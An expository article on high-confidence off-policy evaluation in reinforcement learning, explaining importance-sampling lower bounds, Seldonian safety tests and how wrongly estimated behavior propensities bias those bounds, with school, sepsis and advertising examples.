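# Estimated propensities and hidden confounding in high-confidence off-policy evaluation

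## What does a high-confidence off-policy bound promise?

High-confidence off-policy evaluation is a group of statistical methods for judging a decision rule before anyone uses it. The methods use records of decisions that people or programs made under another rule to compute a lower bound on the average result the new rule would achieve. The bound holds with a probability fixed in advance, often 95%. These methods are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. Earlier methods could estimate a new rule's performance from old records, but they gave no confidence bound for sequential problems. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) supplied one in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. They applied it to online advertising and also pointed to patient diagnosis and automatic anaesthesia, where a bad rule can do real damage, so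 a trial run is hard to justify.

### A teacher's decisions as data

A teacher decides every Monday which pupils get extra help that week. For each pupil, the school records a situation s (recent quiz scores, attendance), an action a (help or no help) and a result. The list of one pupil's situations, actions and results over a term is a trajectory τ, and the number of decisions in it is its horizon. The return R(τ) is a single score for the whole trajectory, such as the pupil's end-of-term mark, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

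A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The teacher's habits produced the log, so they are the behavior policy, β. The propensity β(a | s) is the probability with which the teacher took action a in situation s. The school is considering a different rule, the evaluation policy π, which would offer help to far more of the pupils who are behind. The school wants to know V(π), the average return if decisions followed π.

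Averaging the logged marks estimates V(β), which is the wrong quantity. Comparing helped pupils with unhelped ones is worse, because the teacher helps those who are struggling. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a similar problem, in which counselors assign home visits to families based on a recorded score of family functioning. Regressing the final outcome on the number of visits, without adjusting for the score, gave visits a harmful estimated effect. In every large simulated cohort, the resulting rule was to make no visits, which achieved 81% of the best attainable value, compared with 94% for visiting everyone.

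### Reweighting the logs

Importance sampling corrects the mismatch by counting each logged trajectory more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the evaluation policy would have produced it. The importance weight is a product over the decisions in the trajectory:

w(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

The estimate of V(π) is the average of w(τ)R(τ) over the log.

In a simple example with a single decision, the teacher helps each of 100 pupils with low quiz scores with probability 0.2, and the new policy would help each with probability 0.8. Suppose that 14 of the 20 pupils who got help passed, as did 32 of the 80 who got none. The logged pass rate is 46%. To estimate the pass rate under the new policy, we weight each helped pupil by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each unhelped pupil by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which gives (14 × 4 + 32 × 0.25)/100 = 0.64. Applying the observed pass rates of 70%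 with help and 40% without it directly to the new policy gives the same result, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64.

The general argument takes two lines. Averaging over trajectories that the behavior policy generates,

E[w(τ)R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ | β) × [Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | β)] × R(τ)

= Σ Pr(τ | π) × R(τ) = V(π).

The estimator is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated logs equals the true value. The first line treats w(τ) as the ratio of two whole-trajectory probabilities, although the formula for w contains only action probabilities. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), proves that the two are equal. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the decision-maker's choices and the world's responses, such as how much a pupil learns from a week of help. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel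 in the ratio. The great attraction of the method is that nobody has to model how pupils learn. However, the propensities in the denominator must be correct, because the cancellation in the derivation fails if one is wrong.

### From an average to a lower bound

An unbiased estimate can still be far too high in any one dataset. A concentration inequality limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its true mean. The simplest is Hoeffding's. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the weighted returns of n independent trajectories, each between 0 and some largest possible value b. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

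V(π) ≥ (1/n) Σ Xᵢ − b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

With one decision per pupil, the largest weighted return is 4. For 1,000 pupils and δ = 0.05, the term after the minus sign is about 0.155, so an average of 0.64 gives a lower bound of 0.485. This is just above the 0.46 the teacher achieves now, so the school has some evidence for switching.

The bound loosens quickly over longer horizons because the weights multiply. The weighted return can reach 16 with two decisions per pupil and more than a million with ten. At ten decisions, the subtracted term exceeds 40,000, even though returns range only from 0 to 1. Keeping that term constant requires sixteen times as many pupils for each added decision.

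Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh noticed that the enormous value of b almost never matters in practice. Their example used mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, with 20 decisions per trajectory. They put the largest possible weighted return at about 10^9.4, but the largest they saw in 100,000 trajectories was around 316.

Their remedy is to truncate. Choose a cap c and replace every Xᵢ by Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). Weighted returns are never negative, so cutting off the upper tail can only lower the mean. Any lower bound on the mean of the Yᵢ is then also a lower bound on V(π), and the range that enters the inequality is c instead of b. Combined with an inequality due to Maurer and Pontil, known as the empirical Bernstein bound because it uses the variance found in the data, truncation at a common cap gives

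V(π) ≥ Ȳ − s √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the truncated returns. A low cap throws away real value and drags Ȳ down. A high one inflates the last term. In the mountain-car data the best cap was around 100, which makes the last term about 0.009. The proof requires a cap fixed without reference to the data that enter the bound, so Thomas and colleagues spent one twentieth of the trajectories on choosing c and computed the bound from the rest.

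They then compared four methods on the same 100,000 trajectories, whose average weighted return was 0.191.

| Method | What the subtracted term depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | the cap c and the variance after truncation | 0.154 |
| Anderson | the whole observed distribution, up to its largest value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | b divided by n, and the sample variance | −129,703 |
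| Hoeffding | b divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

All four bounds are valid, but the last two are uninformative because the value was already known to be at least 0. (Both negative figures correspond to a b of about 1.5 billion, somewhat less than the stated 10^9.4, but the ranking is the same with either value.) Anderson's bound performs fairly well because it does not depend on b, but it applies only to identically distributed draws, which here means a log from a single behavior policy. The truncated bound can pool logs from several policies.

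A second test used a simulator of advertising decisions, built from records from a large company's website, again with 20 decisions per visitor. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the truncated bound reached 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement at 95% confidence. With 5 million, it reached 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Two million visitors is not many for a site that gets hundreds of thousands a day, but it is far more people than any school could provide data on.

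Truncation limits the worst case, but it cannot supply information missing from the log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that even with seemingly ideal data, from a behavior policy that picks actions uniformly at random, the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon when the evaluation policy is deterministic. With two actions available at each of 20 decisions, only about one trajectory in a million would match such a policy throughout. The method therefore suits evaluation policies that stay close to the behavior policy. Thomas acknowledges this limit, listing very different policies and very long trajectories among the problems that remain unsolved.

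### How to read the 95%

The probability in the guarantee refers to repeated datasets. If the school collected many fresh logs in the same way and computed a bound from each, at most 5% of the bounds would exceed the true V(π). A bound's coverage is how often it is correct over such repetitions.

The guarantee also covers only the average return. Brunskill (2018), in *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, compares a policy that yields a billion once in a million times, and otherwise nothing, with one that always yields 999 or 1,000. The first has the slightly higher mean. Likewise, a lower bound on average marks does not show whether the new policy works badly for a particular group of pupils, unless the school defines the return to account for this.

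Some users accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a tighter bound. They can use Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, or the bootstrap, which resamples the log to imitate the variation between datasets. Neither method's guarantee is proven for finite samples. On a skewed distribution resembling weighted returns, Thomas found that the bootstrap's error rate was a little above the permitted 5%, while the exact bounds made no errors. The exact bounds are very conservative, so with a small dataset they can fail to certify a good policy that a tighter bound would certify.

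### From a bound to a release decision

A school with one proposed policy can compute the policy's bound and decide whether to adopt it. More often, the new policy comes from a search through the data, and the bound must account for that search. Suppose an analyst tests two policies on the same log, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and releases whichever passes. The chance of releasing a bad policy can be as high as 10%, and a real search covers thousands of candidates.

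Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, deal with this by splitting the data. The user names a performance threshold, usually the value of the current policy, and an error rate δ. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It sets aside four fifths of the trajectories and does not touch them during the search.
2. On the remaining fifth it looks for one candidate policy, the one with the best predicted performance among those it expects to pass the coming test.
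3. It computes the candidate's high-confidence lower bound from the trajectories it set aside.
4. If the bound clears the threshold, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Because the reserved data are used only once, to test a single policy, the probability of returning a policy below the threshold is at most δ, however crude the search was. A poor search only makes the procedure more likely to miss a better policy. In the mountain-car experiments, the exact bound needed about 900 trajectories to find an improvement this way, while the bootstrap version needed as few as 50. The experiments also ran the procedure repeatedly, adding new data as the policy improved, and fewer than 0.6% of runs wrongly declared a policy safe.

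Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, generalized the scheme. Their Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, must satisfy

Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, A(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, and g measures a kind of misbehavior that the user defines. Setting g to the current policy's value minus the new policy's value recovers the requirement that performance should not fall. The safety test is the step that checks this condition before release. With only a handful of candidates the split is unnecessary, since testing each of l policies at error rate δ/l keeps the total within δ. Thomas and colleagues took that course in a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before a meal and g measures the increase in low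 blood sugar. A conventional algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized exactly that. The Seldonian one never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of simulated data. It used the t-test, so its guarantee was approximate.

The algorithm is allowed to return no answer. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) explains that the user can then go back to the existing decision-making mechanism, if there is one. An algorithm that never returned an answer would satisfy the safety condition but be useless, so the designer still has to make one that returns answers more often. Later researchers have kept the candidate search and safety test, which *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) credits Chandak and colleagues with extending to environments that change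 over time.

### The assumptions behind the proof

The guarantee is a theorem, and it holds only where its premises do. Four of them matter for logs of human decisions.

The concentration inequality assumes n **independent trajectories**. If the teacher has only ten hours of help to give, giving one pupil a place leaves one fewer for the others, and 30 pupils from the same class provide less information than 30 from different classes. Helping one pupil must also not affect the others' results.

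**Overlap** requires the behavior policy to have some chance of taking any action that the evaluation policy might take in the same situation. If the teacher never helps pupils who score above 60, the log holds no information about how help affects them. Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound stays valid without overlap, though it may be too loose to use. The missing trajectories contribute nothing to the weighted average, and since returns are never negative, leaving them out can only lower the estimate. Even when overlap holds, propensities close to zero can make the variance enormous, as Rawat notes.

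**Known propensities.** The derivation divides by β(a | s), and the number that goes into the formula has to be the true one.

**Sequential ignorability** requires each action to be independent of the potential outcomes, given the recorded history. The potential outcomes are the results the pupil would have had under each possible course of help. In Rawat's home-visit example, the counselor may respond to anything in the family's record, but not to an unrecorded risk that also affects the child's outcome. If the teacher helps pupils whose parents have promised to supervise homework, and the school doesn't record the promise, the weighted estimate wrongly includes the effect of the parents' supervision in the effect of the help.

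All four depend on the premise that next year's pupils will resemble last year's. In Thomas's medical example, the bound will be too optimistic about the old treatment if bacteria have become resistant to it since the data were collected.

Rawat distinguishes two easily confused conditions. Known propensities describe how the data came about, while sequential ignorability is a causal claim. A teacher who bases her decisions only on quiz scores satisfies ignorability even if nobody knows her probabilities. Conversely, a school may know that exactly one in five low-scoring pupils got help without knowing that the teacher picked the ones with attentive parents.

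When a computer program makes the decisions, it draws each action at random from probabilities it calculates from logged inputs. It can therefore store the probability with the action, and no hidden confounder can have influenced the draw. The 2015 papers assume this. Their dataset is a list of pairs (τᵢ, πᵢ), each containing a trajectory and the policy that generated it. The diabetes study likewise stores a policy with each day's record. Advertising servers can record the policy in this way, but a teacher's register shows only that a pupil got help on Monday, not the probability that the teacher would have decided otherwise. Brunskill's lecture mentions the case of an unknown behavior policy only in a closing list of further questions.

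## What happens when the propensities are estimated wrongly?

A school that has only the teacher's register must estimate her propensities. It usually fits a model that uses the recorded quiz scores and attendance to predict who got help, then divides by the model's probability β̂(a | s) in place of the true β(a | s). Suppose the register contains everything that influenced her choices, so that sequential ignorability holds and only the estimated propensities can be wrong. Fitted propensities sometimes reduce the variance of the estimate, but wrong ones also shift its average, and a confidence bound does not correct for that shift.

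### A correct bound on the wrong average

A teacher helps each pupil in a group with probability 0.5, and the school is considering helping all of them. Of those who get help, 60% pass, so the new policy's true value is 0.6. In a log of 1,000 such pupils, about 500 got help and 300 of those passed. The correct weight is 1/0.5 = 2 for a helped pupil and 0 for an unhelped pupil, because the new policy would never withhold help. The estimate is therefore 300 × 2/1,000 = 0.6. If the estimated propensity is 0.4 instead, perhaps because the model pools these pupils with others whom the teacher helps less often, each helped pupil gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the estimate centres on 0.75.

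Hoeffding's inequality still holds for these weighted returns, whose maximum is 2.5. The trouble is that the mean it bounds is now 0.75. The 95% bound is typically 0.75 − 2.5√(ln 20 / 2n), and its coverage collapses as the log grows:

| Pupils in the log | Typical bound, true propensity | Typical bound, estimated propensity | Coverage with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 92% |
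| 400 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 | under 0.1% |

With 100 pupils, the bound is usually valid only because the allowance for sampling error, about 0.31, is larger than the propensity error of 0.15. More data shrink the allowance but not the propensity error, so from about 420 pupils on, the typical bound lies above the true value. Student's t-test makes a smaller allowance, so its typical bound lies above the true value from about 160 pupils on.

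The school could detect the error, because correct weights average 1 and these average 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Dividing the estimate by the average weight gives 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, the right answer. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant of the method, always makes this division. It fully corrects the error here because the model is wrong by the same factor for every pupil, which is rare in real logs.

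### Underestimates and overestimates

With estimated propensities, the derivation of unbiasedness ends in a different place:

E[ŵ(τ)R(τ)] = Σ Pr(τ | π) × ∏ₜ [β(aₜ | sₜ) / β̂(aₜ | sₜ)] × R(τ).

When the propensities are estimated wrongly, each trajectory's correct contribution to the estimate is multiplied by an error factor. This factor exceeds 1 when the model underestimates the propensities of the logged actions. For example, estimating a propensity of 0.5 as 0.05 multiplies the contribution by ten. Because returns are never negative, larger factors can only raise the estimate, and they can raise it without limit.

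Overestimates are much less dangerous. They shrink the estimate, which cannot fall below zero, so the most they can destroy is the whole value. Had the model put the teacher's propensity at 0.6, the estimate would have centred on 0.5 and the lower bound would have been valid more often than promised. The school might then reject a good policy, but it would not certify a bad one. (If returns can be negative, this protection disappears, because inflating the weight of a bad outcome lowers the average.)

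The harm from a wrong propensity depends on the ratio of the true propensity β to the estimate β̂. *Calibrated and Conformal Propensity Scores for Causal Effect Estimation* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2023) bounds the error of a weighted one-step estimate by the average of |1 − β/β̂|. By this measure, mistaking 0.05 for 0.04 is as harmful as mistaking 0.5 for 0.4, although the first pair differs by only one percentage point. Rare actions therefore need the most precise estimates, but the log has the least data on them.

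A model can't err on the safe side by overestimating every propensity, because the propensities in each situation sum to 1. If it overestimates the chance of help, it underestimates the chance of no help, which inflates the weights for a policy of helping nobody and makes that policy look too good. The candidate search in a Seldonian algorithm therefore tends to favour actions whose propensities the model underestimates. Holding back data for the safety test doesn't protect against this if both stages use the same propensity model, because the weights will be inflated in the test too.

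### Growth over the horizon

The error factor is a product over decisions, so small errors compound. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose that every estimated propensity is within a fraction ε of the true one, and that the analyst fits the model on separate data. Over H decisions, the bias is then at most

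max{ (1/(1 − ε))^H − 1, 1 − (1/(1 + ε))^H } × V(π).

The proof starts from the ratio β/β̂, which lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 − ε) at each step. The product of H ratios therefore lies between the H-th powers of those two numbers. Each trajectory's contribution is off by a factor in that range, and so is the average, because the contributions are nonnegative. The first term in the braces, which covers underestimates, is always the larger of the two.

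| Decisions | Estimate ÷ true value, every propensity 5% too low | Estimate ÷ true value, every propensity 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 2.79 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 13.0 | 0.09 |

Liu and colleagues also show that growth of this kind occurs in a tree where each decision goes left or right and every sequence of choices leads to its own situation. Only the leaf reached by going left H times carries a reward, which is 1. The behavior policy chooses at random. The evaluation policy always goes left, so its value is 1. If the model estimates the behavior policy's probability of going left as (1 − ε)/2 instead of 1/2 at every step along that path, a trajectory that reaches the rewarded leaf receives weight 2^H × (1 − ε)^−H. Trajectories reach that leaf with probability 2^−H, so the mean of the estimate is (1 − ε)^−H, which equals the worst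 case.

In a log of ordinary size, the tree would do little harm. Almost no trajectory of 20 decisions reaches the leaf, so the estimate would nearly always be 0 and the lower bound would be valid but uninformative. The danger is greater when the behavior policy often does what the evaluation policy recommends, because the bound is then tight enough for errors in the propensities to push it above the true value. Suppose that a clinician continues the current treatment with probability 0.95 at each of 20 visits, and that the evaluation policy always continues it. About 36% of the logged trajectories match that policy throughout. If the estimated propensity is 5% too low, at 0.9025, a policy with a true value of 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.84. With 1,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound is about 0.54, well above the true value.

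The worst case occurs only when the errors have the same sign along the trajectories that carry weight. Suppose a teacher helps with probability 0.5 each week, and a model estimates this probability as 0.475. For a policy of always helping, this error multiplies the estimated value by 2.8 over 20 weeks. For a policy that copies the teacher, underestimates for help and overestimates for no help partly cancel. If marks are unrelated to the sequence of help, the average inflation is only 5%. It can't be negative in that case, since the average of β/β̂ over the teacher's own choices is Σ β²/β̂, which is at least 1 for any estimates β̂. Staying close to the behavior policy therefore limits this bias as well as the variance. However, Liu and colleagues note that most evaluation policies in practice are deterministic, such as a rule for when to amputate a limb, and errors cancel least for these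 policies.

The guarantee survives the worst case only if the model is very accurate. Keeping the inflation below 10% over 20 decisions requires ε of about 0.5%, which for a true propensity of 0.5 means an error of at most 0.0024. If the propensity is estimated by counting how often the teacher helped pupils in one particular situation, getting the standard error that low takes more than 40,000 decisions in that situation.

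### Errors in a toy world and in intensive care

Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured the effect in a simulated world where they knew the true propensities. An agent starts in one corner of a two-dimensional map and has 15 moves to reach a rewarded corner and avoid a penalized one. Each move is a step in one of four directions or a pause, and random noise disturbs every move. They estimated the propensities with a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar logged situations and uses the share of each action among them as that action's propensity. They varied the model's accuracy and compared each value estimate with the one from the true propensities.

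An average propensity error of only 0.06 could make the estimated value wrong by more than 50%, even with weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight. The theoretical worst case is much worse than this. If the five moves were equally likely, 0.06 would be 30% of each propensity, and 15 underestimates of that size in a row would inflate the value by a factor of about 200. Much of the error evidently cancelled out, but the rest was enough to reverse most comparisons between policies.

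The same researchers then studied hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which clinicians choose among 25 dose combinations of two drugs. They fitted four kinds of behavior model and compared each with a reference distribution of doses for similar patients. They measured the difference by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between actions to make two distributions equal.

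| Severity of illness (SOFA score) | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.249 |
| 5–9 | 0.152 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.269 |
| 10–13 | 0.210 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 14–23 | 0.199 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.356 |

For the sickest patients, the neural network placed 43% of the probability on the wrong doses by this standard, about twice as much as the nearest-neighbour model. It often gave nearly all the probability to one dose when clinicians had used several. This overconfidence is especially harmful in importance sampling, because the weight becomes huge whenever a clinician chose a dose to which the model gave very little probability.

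The reference distribution, however, has a serious problem. Nobody knows the clinicians' true propensities, so Raghu and colleagues estimated them from the doses given to each patient's 150 nearest neighbours in a held-out set, using a distance formula that gives double weight to features such as blood pressure and lactate. The winning model is therefore the same kind of estimator as the reference it was scored against. If clinicians draw sharp distinctions between similar-looking patients, averaging over 150 neighbours blurs them, and a neural network that had correctly learned those distinctions would score badly as a result. The problem is likely to be worst for the very ill, because fewer patients resemble them and their nearest neighbours are further away.

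In a second test, which avoids that yardstick, Raghu and colleagues randomly divided the patients into two halves. They treated the clinicians' behavior in the first half as the evaluation policy, estimated its value from samples of 200 trajectories in the second, and compared the estimates with the first half's actual average return. The mean squared error was 2.48 with nearest-neighbour propensities and 4.04 with the neural network's. When the first half instead consisted of patients who had never received vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. The random split is the fairer test because patients who never received these drugs were probably already less ill, and no propensity model accounts for that difference.

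because patients who never received these drugs were probably less ill to begin with, and no propensity model accounts for that difference.

The choice of behavior model made almost no difference once the researchers used a doubly robust estimator, which combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. The two behavior models gave errors of 2.04 and 2.02 with the random split, and both gave 3.90 with the other split. The outcome model dominated these estimates, so their accuracy depended on it rather than on the behavior model.

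### Calibration of behavior models

A behavior model is calibrated if, among all the pupils to whom it assigns a propensity of 0.4, 40% got help. Deshpande and Kuleshov prove that for any uncalibrated model, some pattern of outcomes makes the one-step weighted estimate wrong. They also show that if every true propensity is above some floor, a calibrated model never assigns one below it. This rules out a common failure, in which the model produces extreme weights that the true propensities would not.

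Even a perfectly calibrated model can still give a wrong estimate. Suppose that the teacher helps 50% of the pupils in group A and 30% of those in group B, that the groups are equally large, and that the model assigns everyone a propensity of 0.4. The model is perfectly calibrated and the weights for helping everyone average exactly 1, so it passes both of the obvious checks. But if help leads to a pass for 60% of group A and 20% of group B, the estimated pass rate from helping everyone is 0.45, while the true rate is 0.40.

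*Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (Klaassen, Rabenseifner and colleagues, 2025) splits the mean squared error of a propensity model into its calibration error and the variation in true propensity among people who receive the same estimate. In the two-group example, the calibration error is zero and the variation is 0.01. Recalibrating a model can remove only the calibration error. In the paper's simulations of single decisions, recalibration still reduced both the bias and the variance of weighted estimates, particularly for flexible models such as gradient boosting, provided that the analyst divided the data suitably between fitting and calibration.

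The standard measure of calibration error is also poorly suited to weighting because it squares the difference between propensities. Estimating a propensity as 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 barely increases this measure but doubles the weight. *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration* (van der Laan, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the error as a ratio and calibrates the weights themselves. The method uses isotonic regression, which sorts people by estimated propensity and merges neighbours into blocks so that the observed share of treated people never falls from one block to the next. The new weight is 1 divided by the treated share in the block.

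Calibration improves with more data, but perhaps too slowly to keep a confidence bound valid. Klaassen and colleagues give the error of isotonic regression as shrinking as n^−1/3, while Hoeffding's allowance shrinks as n^−1/2. If a log grows from 1,000 to 64,000 pupils, the allowance becomes eight times smaller but the propensity error only four times smaller. Unless the errors cancel in the average, coverage can therefore get worse even as the model improves.

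Studies of clinical records show that it is hard to judge a behavior model by its overall accuracy. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of summarizing patients' histories on four datasets. For rheumatoid arthritis, a logistic regression that used only the previous treatment scored 94.7% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks the chosen treatments above the others. Adding current observations and a summary of the history raised this only to 96.1%, but the cruder model's product of inverse propensities grew much faster over ten stages of treatment. The cruder model scores well because most patients stay on the same drug, but it predicts switches badly. Similarly, in the sepsis data, the previous treatment predicted later doses well but did badly on early doses and on patients whose condition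 was changing quickly.

More recent behavior models can look well calibrated on average. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025) report average calibration errors of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points for 25 sepsis treatments, and 1.3 to 2.7 points for eight arthritis treatments. In the sepsis data, a recurrent neural network did about as well as decision trees, so neural networks are not always poorly calibrated. But the average propensity among 25 treatments is only 4%, and half a point is an eighth of that. If the propensities were underestimated by an eighth at each of six decisions, the estimated value would more than double. The average calibration error doesn't show whether this happens, because it doesn't measure the direction of the errors or how much they vary among patients with the same estimate.

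Logs from software can have the same problem if nobody stored the probabilities. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the researchers had to reconstruct the behavior policy of a health coach built on a language model. Their calibration error was 0.050 for the coach's choice of style and 0.157 for its choice of tool. Underestimating a propensity of 0.5 by 0.157 inflates the weight by 46%, and the method multiplies the two propensities at every turn. The researchers evaluated single turns and did not claim an unbiased value for whole conversations.

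### Avoiding the product

Another approach, marginalized importance weighting, replaces the product of up to H ratios with a single occupancy ratio for each logged decision. This ratio is how often the evaluation policy would visit a combination of situation and action, divided by how often that combination appears in the log. Several methods estimate it without any behavior propensities. The estimates are harder to check than a propensity model, which can be compared with the actions people took, because a log contains no observed occupancy ratios.

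van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a balance condition instead. Under the evaluation policy, visits to any situation must equal the trajectories that start there plus those that arrive from elsewhere, with later visits discounted. They call a set of ratios calibrated if this holds on average among all combinations with the same estimated ratio, and they adapt isotonic regression to enforce it. They prove that the error in the ratios is at most the calibration error plus the error that no rescaling of the estimates could remove, multiplied by an effective horizon. With a discount of 5% per step, the multiplier is 20. The amplification is thus proportional to the effective horizon, whereas errors in a product of propensities can grow exponentially.

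On a benchmark of simulated robot movement, calibration reduced the average error in policy value from 2.99 to 0.710 and helped in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and policy. On a simulated pole-balancing task, it reduced the error from 0.176 to 0.110. But where a few observations had most of the total weight, the average error rose by 16.8%. For one of the four methods for estimating the initial ratios, the value error rose from 0.465 to 1.03 even though the calibration error fell. The tests involved no human decisions. The theorem also doesn't give a high-confidence lower bound on a policy's value, because the part of the error that rescaling can't remove is unknown.

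## Why can an estimated propensity beat the true one?

A school that allocates extra help by lottery knows every propensity exactly. Its estimate of a new policy's value will still often have a lower mean squared error if the analyst replaces the known probability with the share of pupils in the log who got help. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, and it counts both bias and variance. The fitted propensity improves the estimate by correcting for chance variation in who got help, so the analyst has to fit it to the same log that produces the estimate. Reusing the log this way invalidates the usual proof of a high-confidence bound.

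### Correcting for chance

Suppose the lottery gives each of 1,000 low-scoring pupils a 0.2 chance of help, and the new policy would help each with probability 0.8. As before, 70% pass with help and 40% without it, so the new policy's true value is 0.64. The lottery helps 200 pupils on average, but in about one log in eight the number helped differs from 200 by at least 20. In the table, only the number of pupils helped varies, and the pass rates stay fixed.

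| Pupils helped | Passes with help | Passes without help | Estimate with known propensity 0.2 | Fitted propensity | Estimate with fitted propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 126 | 328 | 0.586 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 140 | 320 | 0.640 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 220 | 154 | 312 | 0.694 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

When 220 pupils win the lottery, the log contains too many helped pupils, and the known propensity still gives each of them a weight of 4. The fitted propensity lowers that weight to 0.8/0.22 = 3.64, which exactly offsets the surplus. To see why, let n(a) be the number of pupils who got action a. Then

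(1/n) Σᵢ [π(Aᵢ) / (n(Aᵢ)/n)] × Rᵢ = Σₐ π(a) r̂(a),

where r̂(a) is the average result among pupils who got action a. The counts cancel, and what remains is the observed pass rates applied directly to the new policy.

Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, explain the gain by showing that this is also a doubly robust estimator. An estimator of that kind combines importance weights with a model r̂(s, a) that predicts the result of each action in each situation. For a single decision it is the average over the log of

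Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / β̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × (Rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)).

The first term is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second uses the weights to correct the model's errors. If the outcome model is right, its errors average to zero whatever the weights are. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors cancel any mistake in the outcome model. The estimate converges to the true value if either is correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

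In the lottery example, the outcome model is the average result for each action. The errors for each action sum to zero, so the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Σₐ π(a) r̂(a). But this outcome model gives little protection against a bad propensity model, because the same grouping of pupils produces both the frequencies and the averages. If the grouping leaves out a recorded variable that affected both help and results, both models are wrong.

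The size of the gain follows from a formula in the same paper. Write w for the weight with the known propensity and m(A) for the true average result of action A. Then

Var(wR) = Var(w[R − m(A)]) + Var(w m(A)).

In large samples, fitting the propensity removes the last term. In the lottery example, that term is 1.17 of the total of 1.85, so removing it lowers the standard error with 1,000 pupils from 0.043 to 0.026. An analyst using the known propensity would need about 2,700 pupils to get the same standard error. The remaining 0.68 comes from variation in the pupils' results, which no choice of weights can remove.

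Zhou and colleagues also prove that the propensity model should include the situation even when the behavior policy did not depend on it. If pupils with good attendance happen to win the lottery more often, fitting a separate propensity for each attendance group corrects for that. Their simulation, with two situations, two actions and 10,000 trials, confirmed that both kinds of fitting reduce the error. But by their formulas, fitting the propensity without the situation removed about 37.9 of variance per observation, and adding the situation removed only another 0.0005, because the situation changed the reward by 0.2 and the action changed it by 10.

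### What the known probability is still good for

The result predates its use in reinforcement learning. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, trace it to Rosenbaum's 1987 work on propensities with a known mathematical form and extend it to flexible models that can approximate any sufficiently smooth propensity. With such a model, the weighted estimate reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, the lowest large-sample variance possible without assuming a particular form for the outcomes.

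Their simplest example estimates an average outcome when people fall into two groups and each person's outcome has a known probability of one half of being observed. Estimating that probability separately in each group reaches the efficiency bound, while using the known value adds the average squared group mean to the variance. If 60% of each group pass a test, the variance per person is 0.48 with the estimated probability and 0.84 with the known one.

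The known probability is useful because it implies that about half the outcomes in each group should be present, so any departure from half must be luck. Weighting by one half doesn't use this information. Hirano and colleagues point out that once the counts are fixed, the estimate with known weights is biased, while the one with fitted weights is not. For example, the known-propensity estimate averages 0.694 across all the logs in which the school's lottery helped 220 pupils. *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* (2020) describes these departures from half as an ancillary statistic, a quantity whose distribution does not depend on the effect under study.

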